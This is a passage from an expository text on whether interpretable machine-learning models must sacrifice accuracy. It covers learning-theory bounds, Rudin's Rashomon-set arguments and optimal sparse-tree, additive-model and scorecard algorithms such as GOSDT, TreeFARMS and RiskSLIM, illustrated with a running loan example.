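Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, used statistical learning theory to work out when requiring a model to be interpretable reduces its accuracy. They assumed only that somebody can judge whether each classifier in a class H is interpretable, without defining the term themselves, and called the set of interpretable classifiers H_I. The judgement can depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training examples. The examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the learner returns whichever classifier makes the fewest errors on them, choosing either from all of H or only from H_I.

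How much the constraint helps with estimation depends partly on the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The bank's lookup table has a VC dimension of 1,024, because it can give any combination of labels to the 1,024 kinds of applicant. H_I is a subset of H, so its VC dimension cannot be larger than H's.

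If there are far more examples than the VC dimension of H, the estimation error is small with or without the constraint. The constraint then lowers accuracy unless some interpretable classifier is about as good as the best one in H. With fewer examples, the constraint may lower the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error. The interpretable classifier is then more accurate, as the single question was with three borrowers of each kind. But this gain isn't guaranteed, because a class with a large VC dimension can behave like a much smaller one on the actual distribution of cases.

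Dziugaite and colleagues also note that the larger class can sometimes learn faster. The usual bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks like √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of examples. If the class contains a nearly perfect classifier, the bound can shrink like C/m instead. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and an interpretable class of capacity 10 has no nearly perfect classifier, but a larger class of capacity 100 does. Ignoring constants, the bound is √(10/10,000), or about 0.03, for the interpretable class and 100/10,000, or 0.01, for the larger one. In this case, requiring interpretability increases approximation error and may not reduce estimation error.

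Their last example is about computation and uses rules of the form "approve if (A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)", with three alternatives that can each contain any number of conditions. Such a rule may be easy to read, but no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably learn one in this form, under the same assumption about randomised algorithms as before. A learner that may write the rule differently can learn it quickly, because any such rule is equivalent to a list of requirements of the form "A or C or E", all of which must hold. With ten yes-or-no columns, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible requirements. The learner can start with all of them and cross out each one that an approved applicant fails to meet. However, the resulting list may be far too long to read, and the bound on the number of examples needed grows with the cube of the number of columns instead of in proportion to it.

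In this example, a perfectly accurate, readable rule exists, and the only difficulty is finding it. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) adopts the constraint view and holds that the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The example complicates this definition, because a bank that cannot find the readable rule also has to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

The analysis has limits, some of which Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge. People may disagree about whether a model is interpretable, or want to judge single predictions instead of whole models. The analysis also assumes that the judgement doesn't depend on the training examples, which fails if a bank trains a model first and then decides whether it is readable enough. The bank cannot use the theory to choose a class in advance. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that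 the theory covers only the estimation error, while the approximation error depends on how the world works.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that making a model sparser almost always loses some accuracy, especially when the model is extremely small. But they say there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability once the whole process of building a model is counted, including cleaning the data and choosing the inputs. Rudin's example is her work, begun in 2007, on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression on her team's data. Power engineers could read the logistic regression models, though, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. Rudin says this made the predictions more accurate overall, but she gives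 no figure for the improvement. The three-part formula leaves out such gains because it compares models trained on the same data.

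## Why do simple models often match complex ones?

Rudin argues against a general trade-off on the grounds that when many models perform about equally well, some are likely to be simple. Breiman had noticed this abundance of good models in the same paper as the Occam dilemma. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of one crime.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate the effect with loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition to predict from 23 columns who would default. Seven kinds of model, including boosted trees, logistic regression and an eight-layer neural network, had average test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, but they relied on different columns. Scrambling a column that held an external risk estimate raised the loss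 of the boosted trees by 18% and that of an additive model by only 1%. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and left the additive model's loss unchanged. A single tree with seven leaves matched the neural network, with an accuracy of about 72%.

### The Rashomon set

Let L̂(f) be the loss of a model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model in the class F with the lowest training loss. The user picks a tolerance θ. The Rashomon set is then

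R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}

and the Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to it:

Rashomon ratio = size of R(F, θ) / size of F

For a finite class, size means the number of models, and for a continuous class it means a volume. If the loss is the error rate and θ = 0.01, the set contains every model whose training error is within one percentage point of the lowest. The bank's 12-question tree and its network differ by two errors per 100 applicants, so they count as equally good at θ = 0.05 but not at θ = 0.01.

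*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) shows when a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. It compares a complex class F₂ with a simpler class F₁ inside it. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose debt exceeds some percentage of yearly income. F₂ contains every cut-off from 0% to 100%, and F₁ contains only the multiples of 10%, which are easier to remember. Every cut-off is within 5 points of a multiple of 10%, so a "ball" of radius 5 around any cut-off, which here is a stretch ten points long, always contains a cut-off from F₁.

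If every cut-off between 32% and 61% is nearly as accurate as the best, two separate balls fit into this range, for example from 32% to 42% and from 50% to 60%. The range must therefore contain at least two multiples of 10, and it actually contains three. If only the cut-offs between 43% and 47% were this accurate, no ball would fit, and the bank would have to use a cut-off that isn't a multiple of 10 or accept more errors.

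The general theorem assumes that every model in the Rashomon set of F₂ has a model from F₁ within some distance δ. It also assumes that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant K, two models at distance d differ in loss by at most K·d. The number of simple models in the set is then at least its 2δ-packing number, which is the largest number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit into the set, with centres more than 2δ apart. Each ball contains a model from F₁, and these models are all different because the balls don't overlap. By standard learning theory, the training loss of these models is a good guide to their loss on new cases, with a margin that depends on the complexity of F₁ and not on that of F₂.

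Without the closeness assumption, the simple models could all lie in one part of F₂, outside even a large Rashomon set. For example, no GAM comes close to a rule that gets all four switch positions of the hallway light right. Without the Lipschitz assumption, a simple model could be very close to a good one and still have a high loss.

Rudin and colleagues think the closeness assumption is reasonable for trees because shallow trees approximate deeper ones, and any boosted model can be rewritten as one deeper tree. But that tree may be far too deep to read, so this doesn't show whether a small tree comes close.

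Semenova, Rudin and Parr also considered an artificial case in which F₁ is a random sample of F₂. If F₂ has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 models has at least a 99% probability that its best training loss is close to the lowest true loss in F₂. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must have 5,156 models for the same probability.

### How large real Rashomon sets are

Semenova and colleagues tested the theory on 38 classification data sets from a public repository, using five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, and setting θ at five percentage points. Nobody can measure the Rashomon set of all the models these algorithms might produce, so the researchers used decision trees of depth seven as a stand-in and estimated the ratio by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. Where the ratio was largest, the five algorithms had training accuracies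 within about five points of each other, and each algorithm's accuracy on new cases was within about five points of its training accuracy. No data set had both a large ratio and clear differences in performance between the algorithms.

The "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁷%, but these figures are useful only for comparing data sets, because the ratio can be tiny even when every arrangement of questions can produce a good tree. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to label them "yes" or "no". If just one labelling worked for each arrangement, the ratio would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%.

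The five-point tolerance is a more serious weakness. Breiman's forest beat logistic regression by 5.1 points on the hepatitis data, and he used that gap to argue for black boxes. Under this tolerance, gaps almost as large count as "similar". The relation also doesn't hold in reverse, because on some data sets all five algorithms did well although the ratio was small. Semenova and colleagues suspect that some of these ratios are underestimates, since highly correlated columns can make the ratio look smaller. They still suggest running several standard algorithms first and treating similar performance as a hint that a simpler model is worth looking for.

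### Noise as a cause

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that a chain of four steps, starting with label noise, explains why so many data sets have large Rashomon ratios.

1. **Noise raises the variance of the loss.** Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of cases. Its loss on a random case is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a random 20% of the labels flip, its error rises to 26% and the variance to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19.
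2. **Higher variance worsens generalisation.** With 1,000 borrowers, chance typically moves the measured error of this model by about 0.95 points before the flips and 1.4 points after them. A model that merely got lucky on the training data is then more likely to come out best. Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between true and training loss that grows with the variance.
3. **The analyst moves to a simpler class.** Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, reveals the overfitting. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, the tree depth that cross-validation picked for CART went down.
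4. **The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.** Allowing one more layer of questions adds many bad trees for every good one. The researchers prove this for full trees under some assumptions, such as the presence of enough uninformative columns. On 19 data sets, they also found that the ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more inputs.

With a large ratio in the simpler class, they conclude, even simpler models that perform well are likely to exist.

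This last inference has a gap. The ratio rises in step 4 because the class shrinks faster than the number of good models in it, so the set of good models may well be smaller than before. The packing argument works only if that set is large, because it depends on how many balls fit inside. A large ratio is enough only if the simple models are spread roughly evenly through the class, as in the random-sample case.

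In a more direct experiment, the researchers kept the model class fixed at sparse trees of depth four and flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, repeating this 25 times at each noise level. They used TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every good sparse tree, to count the trees in the Rashomon set. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. So did pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two different sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree. Diversity stayed about the same only in FICO and a data set called Bar, probably because these data were already noisy.

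One reason the set grows is that flipped labels shrink the differences in accuracy between models, as in the diagonal boundary example. With 20% of the labels flipped, a model that was 3 points worse than the best becomes 1.8 points worse and enters the set at a tolerance of 2 points. Whether the bank can rely on this smaller gap depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks mistyped a fifth of the repayment records, the two models still differ by 3 points on what borrowers really did. If the noise comes from unpredictable events in borrowers' lives, no cleaner labels exist, and the bank loses only 1.8 points by using the worse model.

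With 100,000 borrowers instead of 1,000, the 1.4 points in step 2 become 0.14, and the analyst has much less reason to simplify. Simplifying also doesn't always produce a readable model. The researchers found that noise lowers the best number of trees in a boosted model, but a boosted model with fewer trees can still be a black box. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and that their results may not carry over to other kinds of loss. With exponential loss, for example, a single misclassified outlier could determine the whole set.

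Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, ask how much simpler a model can get at a given noise level. They prove that noise acts as an implicit regulariser, with an effect like that of a complexity penalty such as λ. They also list the sizes of trees that match black-box accuracy on eight data sets about reoffending and credit. These trees range from 4 leaves, for German credit data, to 10, for the NIJ data on reoffending. The tree for the COMPAS data has 5.

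### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin divides prediction problems into noisy ones, where the inputs don't fully determine the answer, and non-noisy ones, where they do. Whether a released prisoner will commit another crime within two years is a noisy problem, because it depends partly on things nobody knows at the time, such as whether he will find a job. Predicting whether a patient will develop an illness next year is noisy for similar reasons. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is non-noisy, because the photograph determines the answer. Rudin regards these as practically two separate fields. Complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which she considers non-noisy, but she says they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't". She remembers years in which papers on noisy problems reported improvements in accuracy that were too small to be worth implementing,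 even when they were real.

Breiman's measurements fit this division fairly well. His forest beat the single tree by a wide margin on letter recognition, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, but only slightly on diabetes.

But simple models can also match complex ones when the data has no noise. A four-leaf tree predicts the noiseless hallway light perfectly. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, on which almost any method performs well because the classes are far apart. They do expect a very small Rashomon set when the labels come from a complicated function without noise.

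A trained network is also a function of this kind, since the same input always produces the same output. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off whenever a simpler model is used to approximate a trained one, even if there was none in the original data. For the bank, a small tree fitted to real repayment records might predict repayment as accurately as the network, but a tree of the same size fitted to the network's outputs would approximate the network poorly.

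Noise alone doesn't make simple models match complex ones either. Predicting from a scan whether a patient will be ill in five years is a noisy problem, but its inputs are pixels, and a short tree that splits on single pixels is unlikely to come close to a good network. The closeness assumption then fails, however many good networks there are. Semenova and colleagues similarly concede that depth-seven trees may be a poor stand-in for other models on images. Rudin's claim is best supported where outcomes are noisy and the input features are already meaningful.

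### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against traditional statisticians. Two of them could fit different models to the same data, find that both models passed the same tests, and draw different conclusions about how nature works. Rudin thinks Breiman overlooked that the effect also undermines his Occam dilemma.

Rudin believes Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and interpretability because he compared forests and neural networks with linear models and CART trees, and left out better interpretable models. Traditional statisticians wanted a formula for how nature had produced the data and often didn't check how well it predicted. Builders of algorithms wanted accuracy and didn't mind complexity. Hardly anyone was looking for a model that was both flexible and readable, such as a GAM or an optimised tree. Rudin and colleagues cite experiments in which CART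 rarely produced a tree from the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsamples. This supports her view that the B Breiman gave trees for prediction reflected the limits of CART rather than of trees in general.

In a published comment on Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), wrote that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data. He had tried hard to improve on a single scorecard by adding adjustments for different groups of customers, but nothing helped. The scorecard even did slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception, but Rudin says it was the norm. Hoadley's account covers only one company, but it shows that there was already evidence against the dilemma when Breiman described it.

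The disagreement is partly about what "simple" means. Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Hoadley recommended medium-sized trees with a GAM in each leaf, which many people would find hard to follow. Even a formula with eight weights proved hard to use in the apartment-price experiments.

A broad definition of simplicity strengthens the Rashomon argument, because a larger class F₁ contains a model close to almost every model in F₂. It also makes the conclusion less useful to the loan officer, because she has more to read. If she insists on a model with three questions, far fewer complex models are close to a simple one she would accept, and the theorem may not guarantee that she can have one that performs well.

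### From existence to a usable model

The theorem can prove that a simple, accurate model exists without showing how to find it. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the search can be NP-hard for trees, rule lists, and linear models with integer weights. They add that nobody can check the main assumption of one version of their argument, because that version depends on the true Rashomon set, which is defined by the loss on the whole population.

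Rudin and her collaborators reply with algorithms that find good simple models. TreeFARMS finds all the good sparse trees for a data set, and similar methods exist for GAMs and scorecards. Rudin's group says these methods take minutes on most problems of reasonable size. For the COMPAS data, TreeFARMS produced the 1,365 best sparse trees, and users can browse them with a visual tool and choose among them by their own criteria. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data took 8.1 seconds to find. The organisers of the FICO competition had asked for post hoc explanations because they thought no model of the data could be both interpretable and accurate.

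This answer works well for small trees and moderately sized tables, but less well for larger model classes, where the algorithms may have to sample the set instead of listing it. Rudin and colleagues advise analysts to train black boxes first, to learn what accuracy is possible, and then to try to match it with a modern interpretable method. If that fails, the analyst often can't tell whether no interpretable model is that accurate or the algorithm missed one.

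### The philosophers' analysis

Many philosophers who write about machine learning assume the trade-off exists and ask how to settle it. On a widely held view, somebody has to make a moral judgement about how many extra misdiagnoses are worth accepting for a model that doctors can check. Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that facts about the task can sometimes settle the matter without a moral judgement.

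Grote and Buchholz hold that a trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be achieved and a hard choice between them, in which each option is better in some relevant way. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in this way. Researchers have proved that two common measures of fairness are incompatible, but those measures have exact definitions, whereas interpretability is vague and depends on context. Grote and Buchholz nevertheless assume that the trade-off exists and look for situations in which it can be avoided.

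One way to avoid the trade-off is to build models that are both accurate and interpretable. For this they rely on Rudin's work, including a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes and that she reports is as accurate as COMPAS. They point out that this approach needs structured data with meaningful columns, while machine learning brings its largest benefits on data that lack both. The Rashomon argument may therefore remove the trade-off mainly where black boxes were least useful.

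The other way to resolve the conflict is to show that one aim clearly matters more. Grote and Buchholz give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They conclude that accuracy matters more for now, because biologists treat AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment and nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold. They suggest that researchers might later learn which parts of such a model matter and build a simpler one, but say nobody has tried this with AlphaFold.

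Grote and Buchholz are less convinced by attempts to dismiss the trade-off altogether. The apartment-price experiments might suggest that readable models don't help their users, in which case there would be no reason to give up accuracy for them. But the participants in such studies are new to the model, and Grote and Buchholz would want to see whether the results last once users have had practice.

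Grote and Buchholz's two solutions affect the Pareto frontier differently. A three-rule model that matches COMPAS's accuracy removes the black box from the frontier. Preferring accuracy in the case of AlphaFold selects a point on the frontier without changing it. A biologist who wants to know how proteins fold still has no answer, and deciding that prediction matters more than understanding looks much like the kind of value judgement Grote and Buchholz hoped to avoid.

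## How are accurate interpretable models for tabular data built?

Even if the Rashomon set contains a short, accurate model, someone still has to find it. For tabular data, the usual candidates are small decision trees, additive models and scorecards. As a rule of thumb, Rudin and colleagues recommend trees for categorical data with complex interactions, additive models for continuous data such as large sets of medical records, and scorecards when people need to memorise the model.

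### Optimal sparse trees

CART, the greedy method behind Breiman's grades, never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree, so its users can't tell how far their tree is from the best one. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were less accurate than optimal ones by one to two percentage points on average, and by up to ten points on some data sets.

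Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present an algorithm called GOSDT (pronounced "ghost") that looks for the best tree as a whole. It minimises

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λ·H(d)

where ℓ(d) is the share of training examples that the tree d gets wrong, H(d) is its number of leaves and λ is the price of a leaf. If the bank has 1,000 past borrowers and sets λ = 0.01, each leaf costs as much as 10 errors. A tree with 3 leaves and 150 errors then has a score of 150 + 30 = 180, and lower is better.

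*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) quotes a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four for data with 20 yes-or-no columns, which is too many to score one by one. GOSDT rules out most of them by branch and bound. It works with partial trees, in which some leaves are finished and others are still open to further questions. For each partial tree, it computes a lower bound, which is the score the tree would get if its open leaves were perfect. If the bound is no better than the best score found so far, no completion of that partial tree can improve on that score.

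Suppose the best score so far is 180, and a partial tree first splits applicants by whether they own a home. The search has finished the leaf for the 400 renters, which predicts that they all repay, but 165 of them defaulted. Even if the tree made no errors on the 600 owners, its score would be at least 165 + 2 × 10 = 185. GOSDT therefore discards every tree that starts with this split and puts all renters in one leaf. The search also keeps a second copy of the partial tree, in which the renters' leaf can still be split.

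The table shows this partial tree and three others, each with one finished leaf and one open leaf.

| Errors in the finished leaf | Unavoidable errors in the open leaf | Lower bound | What GOSDT does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0 | 185 | discards it |
| 135 | 30 | 185 | discards it |
| 152 | 0 | 172 | doesn't extend it |
| 90 | 0 | 110 | extends it |

The 30 unavoidable errors arise because some borrowers have identical entries in every column but different outcomes. Any tree gives borrowers with identical entries the same prediction, so it must be wrong about some of them. The partial tree with a bound of 172 could still be the best tree if it is left as it is, but any extension adds at least one leaf and raises the bound to at least 182.

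The penalty for each leaf rules out more trees. Splitting a leaf with fewer than 10 errors can never offset the penalty of 10 for the extra leaf, and a tree with 19 leaves has a total penalty of 190 even if it makes no errors.

GOSDT also avoids solving the same subproblem twice. Renters who have missed a payment form the same group whichever of the two questions comes first, so GOSDT identifies each subproblem by the borrowers in it and reuses the result. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best possible score for each group. Suppose a tree that starts with missed payments scores 180, and the two groups below "owns a home" have lower bounds of 95 and 90. Any tree that starts with home ownership must then score at least 185, which is worse, so GOSDT rules out that first question without solving either group. The search ends when the two bounds for the full set of borrowers are equal.

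The loan officer gets an ordinary small tree and a proof that no other tree has a lower score. If the bank stops the search early, GOSDT reports how far the tree might be from the best. Because the search compares whole trees, it can solve the hallway light example, where neither switch looks useful on its own. But the proof only covers the training data, the chosen λ and the questions the bank allowed, so the tree may not be the most accurate one on new applicants.

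The main limit is the number of possible yes-or-no questions. A debt column with 1,000 different values allows 999 cut-offs, and each counts as a separate yes-or-no column. Some earlier programs saved time by ignoring any cut-off between two neighbouring borrowers with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this shortcut reduces the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of rows, but Lin and colleagues say it works best with a small or medium number of columns.

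### Faster searches for trees

*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) makes the search much smaller by first training a black-box boosted model and using it to guess which cut-offs and bounds are worth considering. The resulting tree is no longer provably the best one for the original columns. *Branches* (2024) instead changes the order in which the search visits partial trees.

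Babbar and colleagues found that choosing questions greedily makes a tree less accurate near the top but hardly affects accuracy near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, saves time by searching all combinations of questions only down to a chosen depth and assuming that CART-like greedy choices fill in the rest. After choosing the top of the tree, it can replace the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. In the experiments, the trees had up to five layers of questions, and SPLIT searched the top two fully. On a data set about bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar test scores.

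A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, tries each possible first question, completes the tree greedily and keeps the question with the best result. It then repeats this in each branch. For n rows, k columns and depth d, its running time grows like n·k²·d², whereas an exact search may face on the order of (2k)^d subproblems. With 100 columns and five layers, that is 250,000 steps per row against 320 billion subproblems, ignoring constant factors. Babbar and colleagues also prove that for some distributions SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while a purely greedy tree is barely better than random guessing. These distributions are artificial, and on real data the accuracy gap is usually a few percentage points at most.

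Other recent work deals with continuous columns directly. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) bounds how quickly the error can change as a cut-off moves. Suppose the best subtrees under a split at 40% debt make 200 errors in total, and the best tree found so far makes 180. Moving the cut-off past one borrower can remove at most one error, so the search can skip every cut-off fewer than 20 borrowers away. *RS-ORT* (2025) also works on continuous columns, but for trees that predict a number, such as the size of a loss. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) had already extended GOSDT to such trees.

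Some exact methods still work poorly when stopped early. They use dynamic programming, which solves subproblems and reuses the results. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that interrupting this process typically leaves an incomplete or lopsided tree that may be worse than a greedy one. A bank with a fixed time limit may therefore do better with SPLIT than with an exact search it has to cut short.

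### Choosing among near-optimal trees

The tree with the lowest score may still be unusable. It might use information the bank isn't allowed to consider, or approve people with more debt while refusing people with less. The bank could add a constraint and search again, but it would have to repeat this for every new objection. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, which instead finds all the trees whose score is within some percentage of the best.

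TreeFARMS runs GOSDT once to find the best score and then runs a modified version with a looser threshold. If the best score is 180 and the bank accepts anything within 5% of it, the threshold is 189. The two partial trees with a bound of 185 now stay in the search, because some of their completions might score below 189. TreeFARMS also switches off two GOSDT rules that could delete good trees that aren't the best. Many trees have exactly the same score, and TreeFARMS stores these in groups to avoid keeping a separate copy of every shared branch.

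The bank can then remove every tree on the list that uses age, or keep only those in which more debt never helps an applicant. It doesn't have to write these preferences into the objective beforehand, and it can also compare the trees afterwards on other measures of performance. In one example from Xin and colleagues, the most accurate tree had a single leaf and predicted the same outcome for everyone. A tree with six leaves had the best balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight however rare one of them is.

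The list also shows which columns a good tree can do without, which a single tree can't show. Xin and colleagues studied survey data on whether people would accept a coupon for a bar. Two columns about how often a person goes to bars were the most important in all the good trees. On the COMPAS data, columns about prior offences were very important to some good trees.

If the bank later distrusts 10 of its 1,000 records, it may not need a new search. Xin and colleagues prove a result implying that the best tree for the other 990 records scores at most 200 on the full data, so a list with a threshold of 200 already contains it.

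Running an ordinary algorithm many times is a poor substitute for this search. On Monk2, a small data set, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 different trees in 46 seconds, while TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ good ones. The full list can be too long for a person to read. For the COMPAS data with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, it has 10¹² trees. The bank can still draw a random sample from such a list or filter it by computer. It also has to test the tree it picks on new cases, because all the scores come from the training data.

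TreeFARMS often runs out of memory on larger tables. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, approximates the same list by using a quick method based on LicketySPLIT to estimate each branch's best score. Suppose the threshold is 189 and the quick method finds trees that score 100 and 92 for the two branches below a question. PRAXIS drops the question because the total, 192, is above the threshold. A slower method might have found trees with a total of 186, so PRAXIS can miss good trees. GOSDT's optimistic bounds never cause this mistake, but they rule out far fewer trees. PRAXIS avoids some of these misses by allowing one branch a higher score whenever it finds a better tree for the other.

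The table gives running times for trees of up to five layers, with λ = 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. SORTeD is another exact method.

| Data set | Rows | Yes-or-no columns | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 7 s | 65 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s | 11 min | 9 min |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 34 h | did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | did not finish | did not finish |

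"Did not finish" means that the method needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. Where an exact method could produce the full list, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. With the same tolerance, the best tree on its list had the same score as the best tree from an exact solver on every data set that both could finish. On one set of news articles, PRAXIS found that tree in less than three minutes, while the exact solver took more than twenty hours.

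These are large improvements, but a λ of 0.02 is a large penalty, since each extra leaf has to correct 2% of all cases. Long lists also still take time. On one data set with 451 columns, PRAXIS took 50 minutes and used 29 gigabytes. PRAXIS also needs yes-or-no columns, whereas *ArborEnum* (2026) lists near-optimal trees over continuous columns.

### Explainable boosting machines

A tree with seven leaves can use at most six questions, which is a disadvantage if twenty columns each matter a little. A GAM can use all of them. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern GAM whose score is

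score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) + a few terms f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_j is a curve for one input, and each f_jk is a surface for a pair. If the outcome is a number, the score is the prediction. If it is yes or no, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The algorithm chooses the curves to minimise the prediction error. Unlike GOSDT, it adds no penalty for each part of the model, because the model's additive form makes it readable.

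For example, suppose the bank wants to predict how many days late a borrower will pay, and it has equally many borrowers in each of four groups:

| Average days late | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 6 | 14 |
| 30 or older | 2 | 10 |

The algorithm builds the curves as follows.

1. It starts from the overall average, 8 days, and computes the residuals, which are the errors that remain: −2 and +6 for the younger borrowers, −6 and +2 for the older ones.
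2. It fits a small tree to the residuals using age alone. The tree outputs +2 for younger borrowers and −2 for older ones, and the algorithm adds these values to the age curve.
3. It updates the residuals, which are now −4 for everyone with low debt and +4 for everyone with high debt. A tree that uses debt alone outputs exactly these values, and the algorithm adds them to the debt curve.
4. It returns to age and repeats the cycle until the predictions on held-out data stop improving.

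In this example, one cycle removes all the error. A real EBM adds only a small fraction of each tree, perhaps a hundredth, and cycles through the inputs thousands of times. It then adds up the trees for each input. Since these trees depend on that input alone, their sum is a single curve with many small steps.

Next, the algorithm ranks pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each pair could explain. It fits surfaces for only the best few, because 23 columns already form 253 pairs. The model still leaves out effects that depend on three or more inputs at once.

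The loan officer sees one graph per input and one coloured grid per pair. For a single applicant, she also gets a list of contributions, such as +4 days for high debt and −2 for age. These contributions add up exactly to the prediction, so the list shows how the model actually computed it and is not a post hoc explanation. The whole model may consist of thirty graphs with hundreds of steps each, so although she can easily check any one of them, she couldn't work out a prediction from memory as she can with a small tree.

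The graphs can also be misleading when inputs are correlated. Suppose all the bank's younger borrowers have high debt and are 14 days late on average, while all the older ones have low debt and are 2 days late. The average is again 8, so the model has to add 6 days for the younger group and subtract 6 for the older one. It can do this through age, debt or any mixture of the two without changing its predictions. If the algorithm adds each tree in full and starts with age, the age curve gets all 6 days and the debt curve stays flat. If it adds a tenth of each tree, age gets about 3.2 days and debt about 2.8. Neither result matches the effects in the earlier table, which were 2 days for age and 4 for debt. Small steps split the effect more evenly, but not necessarily more accurately. An officer who reads the age curve as the effect of age itself could be badly wrong.

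Neural additive models have the same form but use a small neural network for each curve. Each network takes in only one input. Training adjusts all the networks together, rather than one input at a time, using gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trained the bank's original network. The curves are usually smoother than an EBM's, which suits gradual effects, but the networks can have difficulty with sudden jumps, such as a change in risk at the exact age when people qualify for a pension. They have the same difficulty with correlated inputs as EBMs.

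Other additive models use fewer inputs and steps. Rudin and colleagues show one for the FICO loan data that uses 11 of the 23 columns and no pairs. An algorithm called FastSparse produced it in 3.15 seconds, and its test accuracy of 72.3% is about the same as the seven-leaf tree's. They also describe GAM Changer, a tool that lets experts edit the curves by hand. If the bank's risk curve dips for the few borrowers with extremely high debts, an officer who thinks the dip is an accident of the data can flatten it.

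*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods, including EBMs and GOSDT, on 216 data sets. Methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". The bank spends this extra time only once, when it builds the model, while its officers benefit from the shorter model every time they use it.

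### Integer scorecards

A scorecard gives a few whole-number points for each condition that applies, and the user adds them up. This one estimates the risk that a borrower will default:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the last year | +3 |
| Debt above half of yearly income | +2 |
| Less than two years in current job | +1 |
| Owns a home | −2 |

The card turns the total into a probability:

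probability of default = 1/(1 + e^(3 − points))

| Points | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A tenant with little debt who missed a payment and changed jobs last spring gets 3 + 1 = 4 points, which means a 73% risk of default. If she had been in her job for two years, she would have 3 points and a 50% risk. The officer can work this out in her head from the printed table. Each extra point multiplies the odds of default by e, or about 2.7.

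Experts used to choose the points by judgement, or they fitted a logistic regression and rounded its weights. Rounding can make a good model much worse. For example, weights of 1.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 round to 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three of the four conditions no longer affect the score.

RiskSLIM, which Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed, searches for the best whole-number card directly. It minimises

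logistic loss + C·(number of conditions with points)

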